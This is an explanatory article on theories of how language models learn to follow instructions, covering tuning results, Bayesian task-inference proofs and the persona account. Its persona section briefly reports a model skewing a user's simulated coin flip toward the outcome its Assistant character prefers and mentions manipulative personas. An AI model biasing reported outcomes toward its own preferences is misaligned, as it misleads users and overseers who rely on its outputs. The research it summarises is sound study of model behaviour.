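# Theories of how language models come to follow instructions

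## What instruction following is and what a theory must explain

Instruction following is a language model's ability to carry out a user's request made in ordinary words, such as "Translate this sentence into French". Chatbots and AI assistants depend on it, but pretraining, the longest stage of their training, does not aim at it. In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict how each passage continues. Nothing in this training marks a request as something to carry out. On the web, one request often follows another in worksheets, exam papers and lists of exercises, so a model fresh from pretraining may continue "Translate this sentence into French" with "Translate this sentence into German". After comparatively brief further training, the same model writes the French sentence. It also carries out kinds of request that the further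 training never included, and researchers disagree about why.

A user who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back similar requests, one about climate change and one about the big bang. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave this example, which Kahn (2022) reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike explained that GPT-3 continues the request as if it were "text on a random webpage". InstructGPT, its successor with further training, answered with one sentence about people who went to the Moon and sent back pictures.

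### Terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "untranslatable", for instance, might become the three tokens "un", "translat" and "able". Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A base model is a language model that developers have trained only to predict the next token of a large body of text, so that after "The capital of France is" it gives a high probability to "Paris". Multiplying such predictions gives the probability of a whole passage of n tokens (the bar means "given"):

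P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies before the model begins to write, such as the translation request above. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) classifies prompts by the number of worked examples they contain. A zero-shot prompt gives an instruction and no examples, as in "Translate English to French: cheese". A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically between 10 and 100 in the paper's experiments. In-context learning is when a model does a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, given "sea → mer, bread → pain, cat →", a base model can write "chat". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) interprets this as a form of pattern completion. On that reading, it is unsurprising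 that examples suit a base model, since a list of pairs shows the pattern that an instruction only describes.

Instruction tuning is further training of a base model on pairs of instructions and responses; one pair might join "Is this review positive or negative? The plot drags." to the answer "negative". The usual procedure, which Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, set out formally, counts errors on the response only. For an instruction p and a response of m tokens, training lowers the quantity

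−[log P(r₁ | p) + log P(r₂ | p, r₁) + … + log P(rₘ | p, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)]

averaged over all response tokens in the data. The model is still learning to predict the next token, and only the text and the choice of tokens that count have changed. In many of their runs, though not all, Chatterjee and colleagues found that training on the instructions alone, with no weight on the responses, also made a model better at following instructions than its base model. Any theory that puts the whole effect down to imitation of good answers has to accommodate that result.

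Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's judgements of its own outputs. People rank several outputs for the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns from these rankings to score outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. For example, if the raters prefer short summaries to rambling ones, the model's summaries get shorter. Post-training refers to all training after pretraining, including instruction tuning and RLHF.

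### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, was a base model with 175 billion weights. On English-to-French translation, Brown and colleagues measured a BLEU score (overlap with human reference translations, from 0 to 100) of 25.2 with an instruction alone, 28.3 with one example and 32.6 with 64. Examples helped far more from French to English, where 64 of them raised the score from 21.2 to 39.2. So a base model sometimes does what the prompt asks. Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, describes base models as unable to follow arbitrary instructions without further training. That description is fair if it means they don't follow instructions reliably, but too strong if it means instructions have no effect.

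In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) tested whether tuning could replace the examples. They took LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion weights, and rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten phrasings for each dataset. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. For each type they tested, such as translation, they tuned a copy of the model only on the other clusters. They called the tuned model FLAN. Its translation scores appear here beside those of its base model.

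| BLEU score, from Wei and colleagues | Base model, no examples | Base model, five examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| English to German | 7.7 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Romanian to English | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |

The base model could already translate when given five examples. Tuning on other tasks brought the zero-shot score close to that level in five of the six directions, all but the one into Romanian. However, the first and last columns differ in prompts as well as tuning, because the base model received prompts written for GPT-3 and FLAN received natural instructions. Across a wider range of tasks, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when the best phrasing was used for each dataset.

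Three other results from the same experiments narrow the possible explanations. When Wei and colleagues repeated the tuning without instructions, for example by giving the model only "The dog runs." and training it to produce "Le chien court.", performance on unseen tasks fell substantially. The gains therefore depended on the wording of the instructions as well as on practice at many tasks. Tuning helped models of 68 and 137 billion weights on unseen tasks but harmed those of 8 billion or fewer. Finally, of seven tasks that already took the form of finishing a sentence or paragraph, where an instruction adds little, FLAN beat its base model on only three.

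Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, reached a similar result with T0, a model with 11 billion weights. They left four types of task out of tuning, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. They also noted that "unseen" is ambiguous, because a task missing from the tuning set may still have been present in pretraining. Websites that list trivia questions with their answers, for example, are in effect training data for question answering. They checked for leaked test data, but that check cannot rule out earlier training on a similar task. They took no position on why prompts work.

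FLAN and T0 learned from academic datasets. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, instead used requests that OpenAI's customers had typed, most of them for open-ended writing, along with some that paid labellers wrote. Labellers first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Labellers then ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts produced InstructGPT. Raters preferred the 175-billion-weight version to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3.

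InstructGPT also followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its tuning data. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but only with more careful prompting. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities already present, partly for this reason and partly because the training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. When Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, the resulting models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than a model trained only to imitate the labellers' answers. Generalizing to unseen academic tasks is evidently different from satisfying customers, so evidence about one applies only imperfectly to the other.

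### Three questions

People who discuss this record often conflate three questions. One is how models acquire the ability, including what pretraining contributes, what post-training adds, and whether post-training teaches a new skill or makes an old one easier to access. Experiments that hold out tasks from training provide evidence on this question.

A theory must also explain what happens when a finished model reads an instruction. The weights no longer change at that point, so some computation on the prompt has to produce French in one case and a summary in another. Brown and colleagues left open, in a footnote, whether a model given examples learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between training and use, separating how in-context learning emerges in pretraining from why it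 works when the model is in use.

A theory must also explain how reliably models follow instructions. InstructGPT still failed to follow some instructions and to detect false premises. The 85% preference rate doesn't measure how often that happened, because an answer can win a comparison and still break a rule in the prompt.

Answering any one of these questions leaves the others largely open. If pretraining supplies the whole ability, the model might still work by identifying the task or by imitating a helpful writer, and it might fail once in ten requests or once in a million. The same applies to comparisons with humans. Kumar reviews evidence that adults can often do an unfamiliar task correctly at the first attempt from instructions alone, whereas macaques need many trials to learn even simple associations, and proposes that evolution did for people what instruction tuning does for models.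 This hypothesis, from a position paper without new experiments, concerns how the ability is acquired. Even if it is right, brains and language models may execute instructions quite differently.

### Bayes' rule and KL divergence

Several theories treat a prompt as evidence about what kind of text is under way, and Bayes' rule states how evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

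posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure belief in the hypothesis before the prompt, and the posterior odds measure it after the prompt. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the prompt if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a translation follows at one place in a thousand in ordinary text. The prior probability of a translation is then 0.001, and the prior odds are 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001. Suppose also that the prompt contains an instruction to translate, and that this wording is 100,000 times as probable where a translation follows as where none does. Multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of about 100, or a probability of about 0.99. The figures are invented, but they show how a strong enough cue can overcome a very low prior. Five worked examples with a likelihood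 ratio of 10 each would have the same effect if they were independent evidence, because the ratios multiply. If further training raised the prior to 0.5, an instruction with a ratio of only 100 would give the same posterior odds.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same possible texts x, it is

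D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all x. In words, draw texts from P, note for each how many times more probable it is under P than under Q, take the logarithm, and average. The result is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is infinite if P can produce a text that Q rules out.

Suppose that a tuned model translates with probability 0.99 and writes more requests with probability 0.01, while its base model gives each outcome 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the tuned model from the base model is 0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64. Swapping the two models gives about 1.61, so the order matters. Pretraining can be described as lowering the divergence between the distribution of the training text and the model's predictions. In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the divergence between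 the tuned model and its starting point from the reward, to keep the model from drifting too far. OpenAI calls the multiplier the KL coefficient.

### Five positions

Three of the main positions are mostly about what happens when a model reads an instruction. In the first, task inference, the model uses the prompt as evidence about a hidden task or type of document and predicts the continuation from that. Xie and colleagues put this idea in Bayesian form. In the second, the persona account, the model predicts what a consistent character would write, and it carries out requests when that character is a helpful assistant. In the third, an instruction is text that limits what can follow without contradiction, and complying means continuing within those limits.

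Two more positions are mainly about how models learn to follow instructions. One is that models gain the abilities in pretraining, and post-training mainly makes them accessible. The strong form of this claim is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. The other is that instruction tuning teaches answer formats and surface cues, which can raise scores even when the model makes little use of an instruction's meaning.

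## Prompts as evidence about a hidden task

The task-inference account starts from the fact that documents are coherent. After a name and a nationality, a biography will probably give an occupation, while a list of prizewinners will probably give the next name. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer which kind of document it is reading, which the text may never state. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a base model makes the same inference when it reads a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". On this account, the first two lines are evidence for a kind of text in which nationalities follow names, and the model continues that kind of text.

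"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" proves that an ideal predictor of an artificial language can infer the hidden task from a prompt, then tests whether the result also holds for small networks trained on such a language.

### How the artificial documents arise

Each document begins with a draw of a latent concept θ, an unobserved variable that determines what kind of document it will be. The prior p(θ) gives the frequency of each concept. A hidden Markov model then generates the text by moving through a series of hidden states, each of which emits a token. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. In a biography, the state "Einstein's nationality" might emit "German" and then move to "Einstein's occupation", which emits "physicist". The concept sets the probabilities of these moves, so a biography and a list of prizewinners can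 use the same words in different orders.

The probability of a whole document of T tokens is an average over concepts:

p(o₁, …, o_T) = Σ p(θ) p(o₁, …, o_T | θ)

where the sum runs over all θ (for a continuous range of concepts it becomes an integral).

A prompt, by contrast, contains n examples generated independently under one concept θ*, which is the task. Each example has k tokens: an input of k − 1 tokens, such as "Albert Einstein was", and an output of one token, such as "German". A delimiter such as a line break separates the examples, and a test input x comes last. In biographies, "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German", so the prompt is improbable text even under the right concept. This mismatch is the main difficulty in the proof, because the standard theorems on Bayesian convergence do not cover evidence from a distribution other than the one the predictor has learned.

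### Why the wrong concepts drop out

Xie and colleagues assume that the model has learned the distribution of documents exactly. By the ordinary rules of probability, its prediction of an output y after the examples Sₙ and the test input x is then

p(y | Sₙ, x) = Σ p(y | Sₙ, x, θ) p(θ | Sₙ, x)

This is the posterior predictive formula. The model's prediction is the average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by that concept's posterior probability. The formula describes only the model's outputs, so it holds for any model with these next-token probabilities, whether or not some part of the network represents concepts or computes a posterior. This is why Xie and colleagues call the inference implicit.

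By Bayes' rule, the weight of a concept is proportional to p(θ) p(Sₙ, x | θ). Dividing all the weights by the same number, p(Sₙ, x | θ*), leaves their proportions unchanged and gives

weight of θ ∝ p(θ) exp(n rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [p(Sₙ, x | θ) / p(Sₙ, x | θ*)]

So rₙ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example between θ and the right concept, θ*. For θ*, rₙ is zero, so the factor exp(n rₙ) is 1 and the prior weight doesn't change. If rₙ converges to a negative number for every other concept, their weights shrink exponentially with n. At rₙ = −1.5, the factor is about 0.0025 after four examples and 0.000006 after eight.

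It remains to show that rₙ does become negative. Under the distribution of documents the examples are not independent, because the hidden state carries over from one to the next. The delimiter limits this dependence. After a line break the process must be in one of a few delimiter states, and earlier examples can influence later ones only through which of those states it is. Xie and colleagues can therefore replace the probability of the whole prompt with a product of separate probabilities, one per example, at the price of a bounded error for each. As n grows, the average over examples approaches an expectation over a single example O:

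limit of rₙ(θ) ≤ E[log p(O | θ) − log p(O | θ*)] + ε_delim

The expectation is a difference between two KL divergences, D(p_prompt ‖ p(· | θ*)) − D(p_prompt ‖ p(· | θ)). The divergence from θ* is small, since the prompt's examples follow θ* in everything except how they start, and a constant ε_start bounds it. The divergence from θ measures how badly the wrong concept predicts the examples, and it splits into one term per token. The wrong concept therefore drops out if

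KL₂(θ* ‖ θ) + KL₃(θ* ‖ θ) + … + KL_k(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

where KL_j is the expected divergence between the true distribution of the j-th token and the wrong concept's prediction of it. This is the distinguishability condition. In words, the tokens inside an example must count against each wrong concept by more than the odd starts and unnatural joins can count in its favour. If the condition holds for every wrong concept, then as n goes to infinity the model's most probable output becomes the one that is most probable under the task, and no predictor could have a lower error rate.

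Suppose each token after the first contributes 0.5 and the two error terms add up to 3. A ten-token example contributes 4.5, which exceeds the error terms and gives the −1.5 used above. A five-token example contributes only 2, so the guarantee no longer holds. Input tokens count as much as output tokens here, so a longer example can help the model identify the task even if the extra words are irrelevant to the answer.

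A wrong concept that fails the condition must predict much the same tokens as the right one, so mistaking one for the other adds little error. Two further theorems bound the extra error in such cases, and the bound shrinks as the example length k grows. Xie and colleagues say it shrinks roughly as 1/k. That seems slightly optimistic, because the function they use to convert divergence into error behaves like a square root near zero, which makes the guaranteed rate for long examples closer to 1/√k.

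### What the proof requires of text

The proof makes five assumptions. In the table, Δ is the difference in probability between the best answer and the second best, and total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

| Assumption | In the artificial language | In real text |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiter states | Certain states always emit the delimiter, and no other state ever does | A line break always marks a boundary, never just a new line of a poem or an address |
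| Bounded delimiter transitions | From any state, wrong concepts move to each delimiter state with probability below c₂, and the right concept does so with probability above c₁ | Line breaks are not much more typical of one kind of document than of another |
| Limited shift at the start of an example | The starting states of examples lie within Δ/4, in total variation, of the states that follow a delimiter under the right concept | Examples open much as that kind of document resumes after a line break |
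| Task within the pretraining family | θ* is one of the concepts behind the documents | The pretraining text already contains the task |
| Regularity | Under the right concept any state can follow any other and any token can occur; the prior covers every concept | Nothing in the prompt is strictly impossible |

Delimiter transitions in real text can easily require wide bounds. The error term ε_delim contains 2 log(c₂/c₁), so if line breaks can be ten times as likely in tables as in biographies, each biographical example has to supply an extra 4.6 nats of evidence (twice the natural logarithm of 10) to rule out the table concept.

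The requirement that the task lie within the pretraining family matters more. Translation probably meets it, since translations are common on the web, but a request to summarise a lease as a limerick is much less likely to. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might cope with some new tasks if concepts split into content and syntax, since it could then apply a familiar operation, such as copying or reordering, to unfamiliar content, but they did not prove this.

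### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues built a small artificial language called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning dataset). Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, as "Einstein" might pair with "nationality", and a lookup table gives the token for each pair. The entity stays the same from one step to the next with a probability of at least 0.9, while one of five equally likely concepts governs which property follows which. The training set has 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. The tokens are meaningless strings of letters from a vocabulary of 50, 100 or 150.

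They trained transformers (the network design behind GPT-3) with 4, 12 or 16 layers, and an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They tested each network on prompts with up to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, using 2,500 prompts for each combination of example count and length. The correct answer was always the most probable token under the task, so a perfect predictor would score 100%. For both designs, accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicts.

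Three changes to the set-up removed the effect. When the training documents came from a single concept, accuracy stayed flat as examples were added, which makes sense because the network didn't need to infer the concept from them. Training on random transitions also failed, even though the network saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, so varied sequences are evidently not enough unless each document keeps to one concept. Finally, networks with the normal training failed on prompts from five new concepts. The networks in GINC could therefore recognise a task from their training but couldn't learn a new one from the prompt.

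The next table gives results for 64 examples of ten tokens. Loss is the average −log p per token on held-out documents, so lower is better.

| Network | Vocabulary 50: loss, accuracy | Vocabulary 100: loss, accuracy | Vocabulary 150: loss, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50, 60.2% | 1.59, 67.4% | 1.45, 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33, 81.2% | 1.42, 84.6% | 1.28, 98.4% |
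| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33, 84.7% | 1.43, 88.7% | 1.28, 98.1% |
| LSTM | 1.35, 95.8% | 1.44, 95.8% | 1.31, 99.2% |

With the smallest vocabulary, the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers have the same loss, but the larger one is more accurate. Xie and colleagues infer that size may help in-context learning beyond its effect on loss. The evidence is weak, since the 95% intervals overlap (81.2 ± 7.1 against 84.7 ± 3.4) and the difference disappears with the largest vocabulary. The LSTM is stronger evidence that accuracy depends on more than loss. Its loss is slightly worse than the 16-layer transformer's, but its accuracy is 11 points higher, perhaps because its design resembles a hidden Markov model. Loss is an average over ordinary documents, and prompts are rare among those, so two networks can have the same loss and still perform differently on prompts. The theorem doesn't account for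 such differences, because it concerns a model that fits the documents exactly.

GINC also reproduced two oddities of GPT-3. The first is sensitivity to the order of examples. When Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of each of ten four-example sets, accuracy varied by 10 to 40%. The second is that a few examples can give lower accuracy than none. This happened in a version of GINC with twelve concepts and nearly deterministic transitions, where accuracy recovered as more examples were added. GPT-3 shows the same pattern on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unnatural joins between examples interfere with the model's predictions at first, which fits the role of the error terms in the proof.

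They also tested the prediction about length on GPT-3, again with LAMBADA. On short test passages, five short examples (200 to 300 characters) gave 69.8% accuracy and five long ones (500 to 600 characters) gave 70.7%, even though the long examples resembled the test passages less. Repeating the five short examples gave 69.6%, whereas ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The differences are small, but they are in the direction predicted by the theory, which holds that only new text adds evidence.

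### Versions with weaker assumptions

The original theorem needs infinitely many examples, a perfectly trained model and hidden Markov models. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) removed all three requirements. It assumes that documents come from a mixture of tasks, each with some minimum prior probability. It shows that a finite number of examples brings the error within any chosen distance of the best possible, with any chosen level of confidence. This number grows only polynomially as the allowed distance shrinks and the required confidence rises. The argument works even when the examples carry random labels, because the inputs alone can identify the task. Min and colleagues had already found in experiments that random labels did little harm. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning one.

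They call their assumptions mild, but the theorem's conditions are hard to meet. The KL divergence between any two tasks must exceed log(1/(c₁c₂)), where c₂ is the minimum probability of any token and c₁ measures how nearly independent two passages are when a line break separates them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ can be at most 1/50,000, so a typical example must favour the right task by a ratio of more than 50,000. The lemma behind the theorem needs a divergence eight times as large. Long examples might reach such values, but a pair like "sea → mer" would not. The theorem also requires the probability of the best answer to exceed that of any other by at least 4(1 − c₁²). Since this difference can't exceed 1, c₁ must be at least 0.87. Given the task, the joint probability of two neighbouring passages would then have to be within about 15% of the product of their separate probabilities,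 and real paragraphs that share names and subjects are much more dependent than that.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, showed that one useful guarantee needs no distinguishability condition at all. They use the term Bayesian model averaging for a prediction that weights each concept by its posterior, and they prove that an ideally trained model predicts in this way under a general model of hidden concepts that includes the hidden Markov version. They then compare it with a predictor that knew the right concept from the start. Over t examples, the average shortfall in log probability is at most

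log(1 / p(θ*)) / t

provided that the right concept is also the one that fits the examples best. The bound holds because an average over concepts is never smaller than the right concept's own contribution to it. For a task with a prior of 0.001, the total shortfall is at most 6.9, or 0.69 per example over ten examples and 0.069 over a hundred.

Zhang and colleagues also criticise the earlier work for making unrealistic assumptions about pretraining, such as Wies and colleagues' requirement that the trained model be accurate after every possible sequence of tokens. They bound the model's average error on pretraining text and assume that no prompt is more than κ times as probable in use as in pretraining. The second assumption is needed because, for example, a model that has never seen mathematical symbols can't be expected to compute 2 × 3. But κ multiplies the pretraining error in their final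 bound. If few-shot prompts are as unlike ordinary documents as Xie and colleagues suppose, κ is very large, and the bound is uninformative unless pretraining was almost perfect. Zhang and colleagues also connect the theory to the transformer's design by showing that, in a simplified linear setting, attention (the operation by which a transformer weights earlier tokens) approaches Bayesian model averaging, up to a constant factor, as the prompt grows.

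The most recent of these theories separates what pretraining can improve from what only the prompt can. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study regression, in which the model predicts numbers rather than words. The expected squared error is the sum of a Bayes gap, which is the model's distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor, and a posterior variance, which is the uncertainty that remains even for that predictor. More pretraining reduces only the Bayes gap, and at the time of use only more examples can reduce the posterior variance. With T types of task, the part of the posterior variance that comes from not knowing the type is, after k examples, at most a constant times

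((1 − α)/α) exp(−Dk/2) + (T − 1) exp(−Ck)

where α is the prior probability of the true type, D is the least average log-likelihood ratio per example in its favour, and C depends on how noisy the evidence is. The factor (1 − α)/α is the prior odds against the true type. A rare task therefore needs more examples, but not many more. With α = 0.001 and a ratio of 10 per example, ten examples bring the term that contains α down to 0.01.

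In their experiments, a GPT-2-style network trained on a mixture of linear and non-linear problems closely tracked the ideal predictor. After about three examples, the network did nearly as well as a predictor that was given the problem type in advance. The theory covers only a finite number of task types, and the bound on the Bayes gap applies only to a simplified transformer that weights all examples equally. In this setting, the order of the examples does not affect the ideal prediction, so the theory does not explain the large effects of order in GINC and GPT-3.

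### From examples to instructions

These theorems are all about examples, but a chatbot user typically gives one instruction and no examples. Bayes' rule applies to both kinds of evidence in the same way, so one instruction with a likelihood ratio of 100,000 shifts the odds as much as five independent examples with a ratio of 10 each.

Much of the original proof still applies when an instruction I replaces the examples Sₙ, because the posterior predictive formula holds for any prompt. Each concept is still weighted by its prior multiplied by a likelihood ratio. The proof no longer needs the step that splits the prompt into separate examples, and the penalty that step introduces mostly disappears, since an instruction followed by its input is closer to natural text than a string of unrelated examples.

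The limit does not survive. With many examples, misleading ones average out and the prior ceases to matter. One instruction offers nothing to average, so the particular wording has to be strong evidence, and the prior keeps its full influence. A condition for a single prompt can replace the limit. Let

S = Σ [p(θ) / p(θ*)] × [p(I, x | θ) / p(I, x | θ*)]

where the sum runs over all the wrong concepts. The right concept then has posterior probability 1/(1 + S), and the wrong ones share S/(1 + S). If the right concept prefers its best answer by a margin Δ, that answer remains the most probable overall whenever S < Δ. For a task with a prior of 0.001 and an instruction with a ratio of 100,000 against every rival, S is about 0.01, so a lead of more than one percentage point is safe. If the prior is one in a million, the same instruction leaves S at about 10 and guarantees nothing. A user can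 add examples to make up the difference, but repeating the instruction would help much less, because the second copy is hardly independent of the first.

The bound from Zhang and colleagues also applies to instructions. Without an instruction, a model's first response to a task with a prior probability of 0.001 may fall short by up to 6.9 in log probability, a factor of a thousand. An instruction that raises the task's probability to 0.99 reduces the possible shortfall to log(1/0.99), or about 0.01.

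Whether real instructions have such large ratios depends on how closely wording and meaning are linked. *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023) focuses on this link and extends the Bayesian account to instruction tuning. The theory divides languages into unambiguous and ε-ambiguous ones. It attributes the new abilities of large models to Bayesian inference over a sparse joint distribution, in which most combinations have almost no probability. If a sentence has only one plausible meaning, a single instance can be enough to show what the writer intends. Zhang and colleagues point out that Jiang's theory, like those of Xie and Wies, assumes a pretrained model of arbitrary precision.

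However, a model may not comply with an instruction even when its meaning is clear. "Translate this sentence into French" is about as probable in a worksheet of unanswered exercises as on a page where the translation follows. Its likelihood ratio between those two concepts is therefore close to 1, and the prediction depends mostly on the prior. If unanswered worksheets are more common, an ideal Bayesian predictor of web text will write another exercise, as base models often do. Worked examples rule out the unanswered worksheet because they contain answers. This would explain why the base model in Wei and colleagues' tests translated much better when given five examples.

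On this view, instruction tuning could work by making the model expect a prompt to come from a document where requests are answered, rather than from a worksheet that only lists them. Xie and colleagues instead explain the FLAN and T0 results by suggesting that tuning on text in the format of prompts reduces the mismatch between prompts and training data. A higher prior for answered requests should help with instructions of every kind, whereas a smaller mismatch should help mainly with formats that resemble the tuning data. The theorems can't be used to choose between these explanations, because each takes a single training distribution as given and none describes how further training would alter it. Networks trained on GINC failed on tasks outside the pretraining family. Experiments that hold tasks out of tuning can't show whether larger models would do better, because those tasks may still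 have been present in pretraining.

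## Instructions answered by an inferred character

In a conversation, somebody usually replies to a request. In the persona account, the latent concept is that speaker, a character with beliefs, goals and habits. Willingness to carry out requests is only one of its traits. Post-training makes a helpful assistant the expected speaker.

### Inferring the writer

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the general argument for base models. Documents on the web contradict one another, but each usually comes from one author whose beliefs are roughly consistent. To continue an article arguing that swedes are sentient, which few people believe, a model has to predict what else such an author would believe. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations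 then influence what the models write, much as people's intentions influence what they say.

Andreas illustrated both claims with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the propositions in set A, a third believe those in set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions by one author, without naming the author's type. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles and found that a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote A-type text 89% of the time. Because its articles contradict one another, the network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, but it can write as an author who has them.

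Andreas found similar evidence in networks trained on real text. Radford and colleagues had trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews, and the activation of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated. Lin, Hilton and Evans had tested larger models on questions to which the most common answer on the web is wrong. About 38% of answers were true with an ordinary prompt, and 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, the figure fell below 20%. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions, so the difference came from what they implied about the writer. However, the Professor Smith prompt also described a wish to answer truthfully, which could equally be called a task. Andreas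 notes that 42% of answers were still wrong with that prompt, and that such experiments reveal only limited aspects of belief and intention.

### What a character adds to a task

A task and a character are both latent concepts, so the posterior predictive formula applies to both, but a character implies more about other behavior. Inferring that the task is translation gives a model no information about which units to use in a recipe, whereas a character can link the assistant's spelling to its choice of units. Suppose that half of the plausible assistants are British and give recipes in grams 90% of the time, and the other half are American and do so 20% of the time. Before any evidence, the probability of grams is 0.55. If the assistant's earlier answers contain spellings that are 20 times as probable from a British writer, the probability of grams rises to about 0.87, even though the user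 never mentioned units.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, apply this idea to AI assistants. They write "the Assistant" for the character whose replies the model predicts, to distinguish it from the network that does the predicting. A forum version of the post, *the persona selection model*, gives the theory in steps:

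1. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, which includes hypotheses about the Assistant. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training updates this distribution. When developers train the model to answer x with y, hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that answer gain weight, and those under which it would not lose weight.
3. The result is a posterior distribution over Assistants, and the conversation narrows it further.

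On this view, a base model needs only the right context to follow instructions. Askell and colleagues (2021) turned one into a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant in its prompt. Post-training makes such a prompt unnecessary. It can also teach skills that no persona in the pretraining text would have, such as the syntax for calling a software tool, and the model then learns that the Assistant knows that syntax.

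Training can also shape the Assistant through descriptions, without examples of its behavior. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training contained no examples of German replies. This result is hard to explain as imitation of good answers, but we would expect it if descriptions and demonstrations are both evidence about a character.

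If compliance belongs to the Assistant character, it should disappear in text where the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model treated them as part of a computer file and continued with lines of code. One suggestion is that instruction tuning raises the prior for documents in which requests get answers. If it did so for text of every kind, a poem would have been more likely than code. This is a single example, but Marks and colleagues report that tuned models generally write much like base models outside conversations.

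In one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that the user would ask for help with a probability puzzle, and tails meant a harmful request. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it gave clearly higher probability to the outcome that the Assistant prefers, whereas its base model typically stayed near 50%. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations without choosing between them, including that the Assistant's traits may affect the words the model writes for other speakers, and that the network may have acquired preferences of its own. In a shorter summary, *persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that the theory captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete or will stay accurate.

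### How much evidence changes the character

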